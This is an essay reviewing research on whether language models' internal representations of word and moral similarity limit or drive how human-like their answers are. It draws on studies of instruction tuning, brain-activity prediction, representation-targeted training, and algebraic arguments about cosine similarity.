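The gain is probably overestimated. Hakim picked these problems because large models had failed them with the original prompt. Some of those failures will have been accidents of that wording, and almost any new wording would fix some of them, even without asking for brevity. A control prompt of similar length with no word limit would show how much of the gain comes from rewording alone. The two reversals also rest on only 13 and 11 problems. Hakim adds that the four large models had an unusually big deficit, so the effect is likely to be smaller for large models in general.

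A low score may reflect how a model answers as much as what it can do, whether the model is large or small. The triplet task mostly avoids this problem by asking for a single word. If every model gets the same prompt on open questions, long replies could reduce or reverse the effect of size on the answers without any change in the hidden states.

### From small open models to the frontier

Nearly all the evidence on gaps between models' representations and their answers comes from models with fewer than about 35 billion parameters, and the largest model in the spelling study has 14 billion. The frontier models of late 2026 are far more capable, and outsiders can't read their hidden states to check for such gaps.

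Small models' difficulty with the form of a question probably doesn't extend to frontier models. It had already nearly disappeared in the best open models. The base version of Gemma 4 31B scored 85.6% on grammar when tested through sentence probabilities and 84.4% when asked, and the instruction-tuned version picked the right mythological name 95% of the time. It would be surprising if a frontier model often misunderstood a request to choose between two words.

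Recall is harder to extrapolate, since a straight line fitted to results from a few small models is a poor guide to recall in a much larger one. The same Gemma model produced the right name unprompted only 43% of the time. People without access to a closed model's hidden states can still test its recall by asking it the same questions in both formats.

Reasoning is the biggest difference between the models as tested and frontier models, which often write out intermediate steps before answering. Chen and Jumelet switched off the reasoning mode in models that had one, as did Chelombitko and colleagues, and Acharya and colleagues scored only the next token. A model that spells a word letter by letter can count the letters as it goes, so a counting gap that persists at 14 billion parameters isn't evidence that a frontier model can't count them. Reasoning also makes the comparison between representations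 and answers harder to define, because by the time the model answers, its hidden states reflect everything it has just written as well as the original question.

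## Whether training that changes representations changes answers

A correlation across models can't show that more human-like hidden states cause more human-like answers, because models with different hidden states usually differ in many other ways. Researchers can test this more directly by retraining a model to make its hidden states more human-like. If its answers depend on those hidden states, they should become more human-like too. However, it is hard to change the hidden states without also teaching the model how to answer.

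### Instruction tuning and the triplets

Linhardt and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of 14 models. The table leaves out the four OpenELM models, whose best-layer accuracy changed by at most 0.01.

| Model | Best layer, base | Best layer, tuned | Change | Prompted, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | +0.14 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.78 | +0.11 | 0.57 |
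| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.79 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.79 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | +0.19 | 0.67 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | +0.02 | 0.70 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | +0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.82 |

The size of the gain does not predict how well the tuned model answers. All four Qwen models gained 11 to 14 points, but their prompted scores range from 0.44 to 0.79. Llama-3.1-8B gained one point but answers at the human level. Across the ten models, the correlation between the gain and the prompted score is −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero.

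Linhardt and colleagues didn't prompt the base models, so nobody knows how much tuning improved the answers, which is what the causal question depends on. Prompting the base models might not settle it, because many of their replies would probably be invalid. Tuning could then raise the prompted score just by teaching a model to reply with one word, even if its hidden states didn't change. Studdiford and colleagues did prompt base models, but they had no hidden-state scores to compare with the answers.

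The gain in the hidden states may not be entirely real either. Only the tuned models received each word inside a chat template. Qwen-2.5 doesn't use a start-of-text marker, so a one-token word would have been the first token in a base Qwen model's input. Many transformers give the first token unusually large hidden states that barely depend on the token itself. If that happened here, one-token words would all have had similar hidden states in the base models, and the chat template would have prevented this by moving them to a later position.

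This is a guess, but it would explain why the base Qwen models score 0.66 or 0.67 at every size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It would be odd for four models of such different sizes to have learned equally poor word meanings. Linhardt and colleagues also found that the residual-stream layers of the base Qwen and Minitron models matched human disagreement unusually poorly given their choice accuracy. A researcher could check this guess by putting a short neutral text before each word in the base models, or by scoring triplets of one-token words separately.

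### Brain activity and reading times

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared how instruction tuning affects an internal measure and an external one. The study tested 8 base models and 17 tuned versions of them, with 77 million to 33 billion parameters. For the internal measure, the researchers used recordings of brain activity from people reading or listening to stories and sentences. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict the recordings from the model's hidden states, then correlated its predictions with recordings not used to fit it. The model's score was its best layer's correlation.

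Tuning raised this score by a relative 6.2% on average, but the absolute changes are small. For instance, LLaMA-13B scored 0.220 and its tuned version, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.229. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing, possibly because they were already close to the limit set by noise in the recordings.

As the external measure, Aw and colleagues correlated how improbable each word was under the model with how long 179 people took to read it. Tuning did not generally improve this match, which stayed the same or got worse for half of the tuned models. The brain score rose with model size (a correlation of 0.95 with the logarithm of the parameter count), but the match with reading times had no significant relation to size, the reverse of the pattern in the triplet study.

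So tuning can make hidden states more predictive of brain activity without making this kind of behaviour more human-like. But reading times are a poor measure of answers, because the model doesn't answer anything in this test. Instruction tuning also trains the model to write good responses, which could easily make its word probabilities fit ordinary stories less well.

Aw and colleagues also ran a control that the triplet study lacks. They tuned LLaMA-7B on a set of instructions and responses, then trained a second copy on the same data with the instructions removed. The brain score rose in both copies, but less in the one without instructions. Some of the gain from instruction tuning therefore comes from training on more text. They saw similar trends in preliminary tests of Gemma and LLaMA-2 models.

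Training directly on brain recordings has been less successful. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned three older models on people's moral judgments, on brain recordings of people making such judgments, or on both, but the brain scores did not significantly improve. Murphy (2026) argues more generally in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a model and the brain can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one, since different mechanisms can produce the same match.

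### Information that only the tuned model uses

Instruction tuning can also change answers by connecting them to information that the base model already had. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied a clear case in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They gave both accounts to the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B and recorded the output score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".

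| Measurement | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 92% | 97% |
| Shift in the Yes-minus-No score | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and judgment directions, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the two accounts almost equally well in both versions, but only the tuned version's judgment depended on which account it had read. The last row gives a possible explanation. The framing direction is the average hidden state for sympathetic accounts minus the average for condemning ones. The judgment direction is the "Yes" row of the output matrix minus the "No" row. In the base model the two directions are almost at right angles, so moving the hidden state along one barely changes its position along the other. Tuning turned the framing direction partly towards the judgment direction.

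Konrad and colleagues then replaced the outputs of ten attention heads in the tuned model with their average values, which cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads barely changed it. This is good evidence that the tuned model uses the framing information. The evidence that the base model can't use it is weaker. Even though the two models are matched, the base model may not treat the prompt as a yes-or-no question, in which case its Yes and No scores would mean little.

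A change to a model's representations can ruin its answers without changing a similarity score. Suppose someone applied the same rotation to every hidden state at one layer of a model. The angles between hidden states would stay the same, and so would every cosine and the choice accuracy on the triplets. But the later layers would receive vectors pointing in the wrong directions, and the model would write nonsense.

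Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, used rotation to let one model use another's hidden states. They gave the first model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with the second model's hidden state at "France", rotated and rescaled. When the swap works, the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". Across 12 base models, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the first model's own hidden state at "France".

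The swap changes one hidden state and none of the model's weights, so it can't have taught the model anything about format. It also recovered 18% of the facts that a model stored but failed to recall, which suggests that a poor hidden state sometimes stops a model from answering. But the swap replaces everything the hidden state contains about Germany, including which country it is, so it doesn't show what would happen if *Germany* merely moved closer to *France*. In *Tracing moral foundations in large language models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) shifted models' moral answers in predictable ways by pushing their hidden states along particular directions, but this too tests the directions rather than the similarities.

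### Training the similarities directly

The closest study to the experiment that the triplet results call for is on moral judgment. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) start from prototype theory, the psychological theory that people organise a concept around central cases. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and some acts are likewise more typical examples of cruelty than others. In 23 models, they found that hidden states often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect how typical an act was of its category. Neither larger models nor later stages of training fixed this.

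The researchers then trained models so that the similarities among the models' hidden states matched the categories in people's moral judgments. This method, representational similarity optimisation, does not score written responses. For comparison, they trained models on the same 251,334 moral annotations in the usual way, by rewarding the right answers.

| What the training targeted | Explicit moral judgments | Moral categories in the hidden states | Resistance to adversarial prompts |
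|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Learned as intended | Largely unchanged | Worse |
| Hidden-state similarities | Smaller improvement | Closer to people's | Better |

Both methods used the same annotations, so better data can't explain the difference between the models. The first row shows that a model can learn to give human-like answers while its hidden states stay organised much as before. The second row matters more here because the answers improved even though the training never targeted them. The improvement in resistance to adversarial prompts also held across model sizes, benchmarks and types of attack.

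It's less certain that the *similarities* caused the improvement. The targets came from human moral judgments, so the training also put information about the right judgment into the hidden states. The probe-based edits to multiple-choice answers had the same weakness. To isolate the effect of a human-like arrangement, a researcher would need to train another model just as hard towards a scrambled version of it. If that model resisted attacks equally well, the improvement wouldn't depend on the human-like arrangement.

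An earlier study by some of the same researchers had a similar result in one model. In *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, Li, Teng and Wang (2026) split the hidden states of Qwen3-8B into simpler features, picked out the ones related to morality and rearranged them to match human judgments. The altered model won 75% of pairwise comparisons on Flames, an adversarial test.

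Training on behaviour doesn't always make models easier to attack, though. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models towards moral choices, then attacked them with prompts that assigned them a persona. In tests where a 27-billion-parameter model acted as an agent, training cut the average harm done by the attacks from 0.162 to 0.031. On a set of yes-or-no moral questions, the trained models were also slightly more robust, but training lowered their accuracy without any attack from 78.0% to 66.5%. That drop may explain some of the robustness, because a model that starts closer to the 50% expected from guessing has less accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues used different training methods and attacks, so both findings can be right.

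Training can also disrupt the form of a reply. In the same experiment, up to 82% of the trained models' replies at 9 billion parameters were unparseable under some attacks, while the untrained model replied normally. Counting those replies as wrong would have made it look as if moral training had damaged the model's moral judgment.

Li and colleagues' result applies only partly to word similarity, because their models had poorly organised moral categories and so had plenty of room to improve. In the triplet study, the small models' hidden states already match people well, so making them slightly better probably wouldn't improve the models' answers much.

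### An experiment on word similarity

To find out whether answers to the triplets depend on the similarities between hidden states, a researcher would have to change the similarities, keep the model's skill at answering constant, and then ask the question. Suppose *h* is the target that people chose, *r* is the one they rejected and *a* is the anchor. The training could minimise this loss, added up over many triplets:

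loss = −log σ([cos(*a*, *h*) − cos(*a*, *r*)] / τ)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and τ controls how steep it is. When τ is 0.1, a model in which *cat* has a cosine of 0.5 with *rat* and 0.3 with *meow* has a loss of 2.13. If training swapped the two cosines, the loss would fall to 0.13.

To keep training from changing how well the model handles the question format, the researcher would penalize any change in its output probabilities on unrelated questions of the same form, such as which of two words is longer. After training, the share of invalid answers, the effect of word order and the accuracy on those unrelated questions should be the same as before. The new similarities should also appear when the words are inside the triplet question, since training on isolated words might not carry over.

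The test words must not appear in the training triplets, or the model could memorise the answers. If the researcher split the words randomly in half, only about one judged triplet in eight would have all three words in the test half. That would leave around 320 triplets for testing and a standard error of more than two percentage points. It would be better to train on human similarity judgments from another source and keep the judged triplets for testing.

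Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B would be a good pair to compare because both almost always give valid answers. Suppose raising the smaller model's best-layer score left its prompted score near 0.48, while training it only on answers raised the prompted score to 0.80 without changing the similarities. That would mean its problem is in answering rather than in how it arranges word meanings.

The larger model scores 0.82 on both, which leaves little room for improvement, so it would be more informative to make its similarities worse by reversing the human choices in the loss. Lowering the best-layer score from 0.82 to 0.65 would change the hidden-state choice on at least 430 of the 2,539 triplets. If the model relies on these similarities, its written answers should change on many of the same triplets and on few others. If they change just as often on triplets where the hidden-state choice stayed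 the same, the training has probably damaged the model more generally.

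## Is representational alignment an upper limit on behavioural alignment?

Linhardt and colleagues compare models' hidden states with their answers and conclude that the results leave open the possibility that "representational alignment forms an approximate upper bound on behavioral alignment". If so, a model's answers would match people no better, or only slightly better, than its best layer does.

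The suggested limit could apply only to the models tested or to language models in general. Of the 11 tested models with usable answers, seven answer less well than their best layer would suggest, two answer equally well, and two do better by a single point. A general limit would also have to hold for untested models, so it needs a reason why hidden states would limit how well a model can answer. There is a sound reason, but the limit it sets is much weaker than the cosine score.

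### The limit that does hold

A model computes its reply from hidden states, so the reply can't draw on information that those states lack. Suppose the hidden state at the point where the reply begins could take only three values:

| Hidden state | Share of triplets | People chose the first-named word | Best reply | Reply matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | First | 90% |
| B | 30% | 60% | First | 60% |
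| C | 20% | 20% | Second | 80% |

The best rule matches people on 79% of triplets (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8). No other rule can do better, because triplets that share a hidden state must get the same reply. Adding randomness to the reply doesn't help either, since it only averages over worse rules. In general, if P(*s*) is the share of triplets with state *s*, and P(first | *s*) is how often people chose the first-named word on those triplets:

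highest possible accuracy = Σ P(*s*) × max[P(first | *s*), 1 − P(first | *s*)]

In a real model, this limit is nearly useless. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and almost every triplet question will produce a different hidden state. A rule that looked up each state in a table and returned the human choice would score 100%, so the formula sets the limit at 100%.

A tighter upper limit requires a narrower set of readouts, such as all weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. But the limit then applies to the model's answers only if the model's own readout belongs to that set. The model's readout does belong at the last layer, because its preference between two one-token words is a weighted sum of the final hidden state after the model rescales that state to a standard size, as *ARO* (2026) describes. A researcher who searched every possible pair of output rows would therefore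 find one that did at least as well as the model's own.

### Why cosine accuracy is not that limit

The cosine readout is one fixed, untrained rule, and a model's later layers may apply a better one. Even a trained readout can be less accurate than the model's answers. For example, Gemma 4 picked mythological names 26 points more accurately than a probe on its hidden states.

The cosine depends most on the numbers that vary a lot between words, even if other numbers matter more for the answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the hidden numbers and the hard one only about 5%. By RSA, this network looked very similar to one that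 computed only the easy feature.

Something similar could happen with *cat*. If type accounts for most of a model's hidden states and association for only a small part, *cat* will have a higher cosine similarity to *rat* than to *meow*, but later layers can still use the small part to answer "meow". Nobody has shown that this happens in the triplet models, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted data. The encrypted numbers look random, so their similarities don't reflect the content, but the decrypted result is correct.

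The cosine score is also computed from isolated words, whereas the model has all three words in its input when it replies. The fact that cats meow might be stored in weights that have an effect only when "cat" and "meow" are both present, and the isolated states would then not reflect it.

Extracting the word representations differently would give different scores. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used pairs of descriptions and words as context before reading a model's hidden states, then compared the resulting similarities with people's ratings of 999 word pairs. Context usually makes hidden states better at predicting human ratings, so this method might well give a higher triplet score. That would raise the supposed limit on the model's answers without any change to the model.

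In a reasoning model, the state that produces the answer differs even more from the representations of the isolated words. The best-readout argument still applies to the state just before the final answer, but by then the model may have written several hundred words about cats and the sounds they make.

### Models above the supposed limit

Gemma2-9B scores 0.83 on its answers and 0.82 on its best layer, and Phi-3.5-mini scores 0.78 and 0.77. Neither one-point difference is convincing evidence against an upper limit. Both of a model's scores come from the same triplets, so the standard error of the difference depends on how often only one of the two choices, the model's answer or its best layer's, is right. If this happens on more than about 6% of triplets, a one-point difference is less than two standard errors. If the errors were independent, it would happen on nearly 30%. Rounding alone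 could also account for most of a one-point difference.

The larger DeepSeek-R1 model is a much clearer exception: its answers score 80% and its best layer scores 71%. The difference is more than five standard errors, no matter how much the two sets of errors overlap. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because their score comes from the best of many layers, while the answers' score includes the 7% of replies that were invalid.

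The model's mathematical training, rather than its reasoning, may explain the low hidden-state score. Either way, the answers score nine points higher than the hidden states, which is a large excess even for an "approximate" bound.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by making the same model answer without writing out any reasoning. If its accuracy fell to about 71%, the reasoning would probably account for the difference. If it stayed near 80%, the cosine would be missing information that the model can use without that reasoning.

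The other models' answers could hardly have scored higher than their hidden states. Their best layers all score between 77% and 82%, and there isn't much room above that because human disagreement limits both scores. No model can reliably predict the majority in a nearly even vote. If every hidden-state score is already close to the practical maximum, the answers will seem to stay below the hidden-state scores whether or not the hidden states restrict them.

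A fair test needs models with low hidden-state scores and usable answers. The DeepSeek model is one, and it exceeds the limit. The base versions of Qwen-2.5 and Minitron would also be good candidates, since their best layers score only 59% to 67%. Linhardt and colleagues didn't prompt them, but a few worked examples in the prompt might get one-word replies. If the answers from any of these models scored 75%, that would be another clear exception.

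### The same answers with different similarities

A short piece of algebra shows that a model's answers don't determine its cosines. Let *h* be the final hidden state and *W* the output matrix, so that the output scores are *Wh*. Now take any invertible matrix *A*, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *A*⁻¹, can undo. Replace every final state *h* with *Ah* and replace *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The new output scores are:

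(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Wh*

Every output score and every reply stays the same, but the cosines usually change. For example, suppose each state has two numbers, and *A* multiplies the first by 10 and leaves the second alone. The table also includes one row of the output matrix, chosen as (2, 3).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Option 1 | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Option 2 | (0.2, 1) | (2, 1) |
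| Cosine of anchor and option 1 | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| Cosine of anchor and option 2 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| Output row | (2, 3) | (0.2, 3) |
| Output score at the anchor's state | 5 | 5 |

The change brings option 1 closer to the anchor than option 2, so the cosine readout switches from option 2 to option 1. The output score is 5 both before the change (2 × 1 + 3 × 1) and after it (0.2 × 10 + 3 × 1).

Centring the hidden states doesn't prevent this, because the average state changes in the same way as all the others. Dividing each number by its standard deviation, as Timkey and van Schijndel did, would cancel this *A*, but not one that mixes the two numbers.

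The same method can lower a model's cosine score far below the rate at which its answers match people's. Suppose a model answers 82% of triplets as people do, and many of the numbers in its final states have nothing to do with word meaning. If *A* makes those numbers enormous, the cosines will depend almost entirely on them, and the choice accuracy at that layer will fall towards 50%, while the written answers still match people's on 82% of triplets. The cosine score of the final states is therefore not a general upper limit on how often a model answers as people do.

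*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) describes the same freedom in a type of model that matches users with products. With one common training objective, the individual numbers in the users' and products' embeddings can be rescaled without changing any prediction, but the cosines between products depend on the rescaling. A slightly different penalty on large numbers removes this freedom.

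*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that researchers should prefer measures that such changes do not affect. For triplets, one option is to rescale and decorrelate the numbers before taking cosines, which cancels the effect of any *A*. But Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per state and the triplet collection has only 6,433 words, so the correction would be very imprecise.

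### How far the algebra applies to real transformers

Part of this swap is easy to carry out in a real model. Llama and Qwen models use a step called RMSNorm before the output matrix. It scales the hidden state to a standard size and then multiplies each number by its own learned factor, called a gain. Researchers can move these gains into the next weight matrix without changing the result, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It follows that multiplying one gain by 10 and dividing the matching column of the output matrix by 10 changes no answers. That is exactly the *A* in the example. (Some models use one matrix for both input and output, and they would first need a separate copy.)

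However, this edit changes the states after RMSNorm, whereas Linhardt and colleagues measured the residual stream and the outputs of the sub-blocks. The residual stream can be changed in far fewer ways without altering the model's outputs. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies which changes of coordinates, applied throughout such a model, preserve its outputs. If the gains are left as they are, the numbers in the residual stream can only be reordered or have their signs flipped. If the gains are moved into neighbouring weights, any rotation is possible. In tests on seven models, rearranging the numbers in the permitted ways changed the output scores by no more than about 0.0001.

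None of these changes affects a cosine, so the swap can't simply be repeated on the residual stream. But Sweeney's result covers only changes of coordinates, and two models might also compute the same outputs in ways that aren't related by any change of coordinates.

There is more freedom inside the sub-blocks. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying some of an attention head's weights by any positive number and dividing others by the same number doesn't change what the head adds to the residual stream. The same kind of rescaling works for individual neurons in Llama-style MLPs, so cosines between the activities of those neurons are partly arbitrary. This doesn't affect the triplet scores, which used each sub-block's output.

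Even without an exact swap, cosines can depend on numbers with little influence on behaviour, as with the rogue dimensions in GPT-2 and XLNet. A more recent case comes from *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which looked for the direction in a model's hidden states that marks a sentence as negative and compared these directions across four languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the average cosine between languages was 0.96. One number made up about 90% of each direction's squared length, and setting it to zero cut the average cosine to 0.64. Yet the directions without it worked just as well for adding or removing "not" in the model's translations. The Qwen and Llama models had no comparable number, and their cosines barely changed. Cosines may therefore be more misleading in some model families than in others, which is a problem for any limit meant to apply to all of them.

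### Do similar outputs require similar hidden states?

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked how similar two models' final states must be if their outputs are similar. Earlier researchers had shown that if the outputs are identical, and the final states and the output rows use every dimension, some invertible matrix *A* turns one model's final states into the other's. Such models can therefore differ at that layer only by a swap like the one in the example, but that is enough to change the cosines.

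Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models whose outputs are merely close. They began with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the other gives it *q*(*y*), then:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

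The sum runs over all possible answers, and the researchers averaged the result over inputs. This average is zero when the two models agree completely. They proved that however small the KL divergence is, some pairs of models have final states that are not even approximately related by a matrix.

Their proof uses a model in which inputs with the same best answer form a cluster of hidden states near that answer's output row. To make the second model, they swapped the positions of the clusters, along with their output rows. Each input keeps its best answer, but its neighbours are different. For instance, both models might have "meow" as their best answer, while the runner-up is *rat* in one and *carburettor* in the other. The researchers then made all the output rows longer, which brings the probability of the best answer close to 1 in both models and makes the runners-up so improbable that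 they hardly affect the KL divergence.

In a simulation, lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation of the hidden states, which is 1 when a matrix relates two sets of states perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues also proved a positive result, using a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities. On this scale, the difference between one in a million and one in a billion is large, so unlikely answers count too. If two models are within a distance ε of each other and their final states have *M* numbers, then:

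dissimilarity of hidden states ≤ 2*M*ε

The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so with 4,096 numbers the formula is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. The measure also ignores differences that an invertible matrix can undo, so two models could have a dissimilarity of zero and still make different choices based on cosine similarity.

A follow-up by much the same team, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler version of the positive result, based on the average squared difference between two models' output scores. A small difference guarantees that a matrix nearly relates their final states. The KL divergence gives a guarantee of this kind only if no answer's probability is below some minimum τ:

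squared difference in output scores ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, τ is at most 1/128,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 70 million. Even a KL divergence of one millionth would allow a squared difference of about 70, so the guarantee has little practical value.

These theorems cover only the final states. No equivalent theory exists yet for the earlier layers, where a model's best triplet score may well occur.

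### Whether training produces such models

A defender of the upper bound could reply that training seldom produces these models, even though they are mathematically possible. The two-number example supports this. Its *A* raises the total squared length of the three hidden states from 4 to 206 but lowers that of the output row only from 13 to 9. A training method that favours small numbers would avoid such a solution.

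Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for two-layer linear networks. The first layer turns an input *x* into a hidden state *W*₁*x*, and the second turns that into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. As before, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output the same for any invertible matrix *Q*, so the hidden states can be arranged in almost any way. In a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, the researchers arranged them in the shape of an elephant.

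They then found that requiring networks to tolerate noise in their weights rules out such arbitrary arrangements, while requiring them to perform well on new data or cope with noisy inputs does not. The networks that lose the least accuracy when their weights are noisy are those with the smallest combined size of hidden states and output weights. These networks all have the same similarities between hidden states, and those similarities reflect the task. If training favours robust or small solutions, separately trained networks should therefore end up with similar arrangements.

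Braun and colleagues tested whether this carries over to more realistic networks by training one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Its neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so the simple algebra no longer covers every case. The researchers could still rearrange the hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted digit in the training set. Several other changes, such as adding neurons that nothing later in the network uses, left the outputs exactly the same but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as in the simpler networks.

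Results from trained models partly support the defender. In small classification experiments, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar hidden states. Sweeney found that when a language model is trained further, each number in its hidden state mostly keeps its original role. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that cosines are meaningful when training fixes the length of each list of numbers, because this rules out stretching. RMSNorm fixes the length but then applies gains that can change it, so language models meet this condition only partly, at best.

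But ordinary training can also produce models with similar answers and different hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues trained two image classifiers from different random starting points and got almost the same test loss, 1.18 and 1.19. The hidden states for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one classifier, and between those for cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the two classifiers' hidden states was 0.55. However, each hidden state had only two numbers, which makes unrelated classes more likely to end up next to each other. The classifiers' outputs also weren't especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

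Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher" of equal or larger size, provides a stronger example. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between their outputs. In the follow-up study, Nielsen and colleagues used this method on pictures of birds, and the students identified the type of bird at least as well as their teachers. But a classifier trained on the students' hidden states to recognise details such as crest colour did only slightly better than the 3% expected from guessing. Students that copied the teacher's output scores directly kept much more of this information. The result could matter for language models of the size Linhardt and colleagues studied, since their set includes Minitron models, which were made by pruning and distillation, but nobody has tested it on them.

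Even when different models arrange their inputs similarly, the arrangement may also not reflect how the models interpret those inputs. Wu and Khosla gave one language model a set of sentences and another model altered versions with mostly the same words but different meanings. When the alteration changed the grammatical structure, who did what to whom, or the links between sentences, the similarities between sentences in the two models matched almost as well as they did without the alteration. Wu and Khosla concluded that this agreement came largely from shared words. Only changes to negation and related logic reduced it substantially, from an RSA score of 0.43 to 0.18.

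If training does favour orderly arrangements, hidden-state scores and answers may go together more often than is mathematically necessary. The bound would then be a useful rule of thumb for models trained in similar ways. A model could still answer better than its cosines suggest, and changing the training or letting the model reason before answering could break the pattern.
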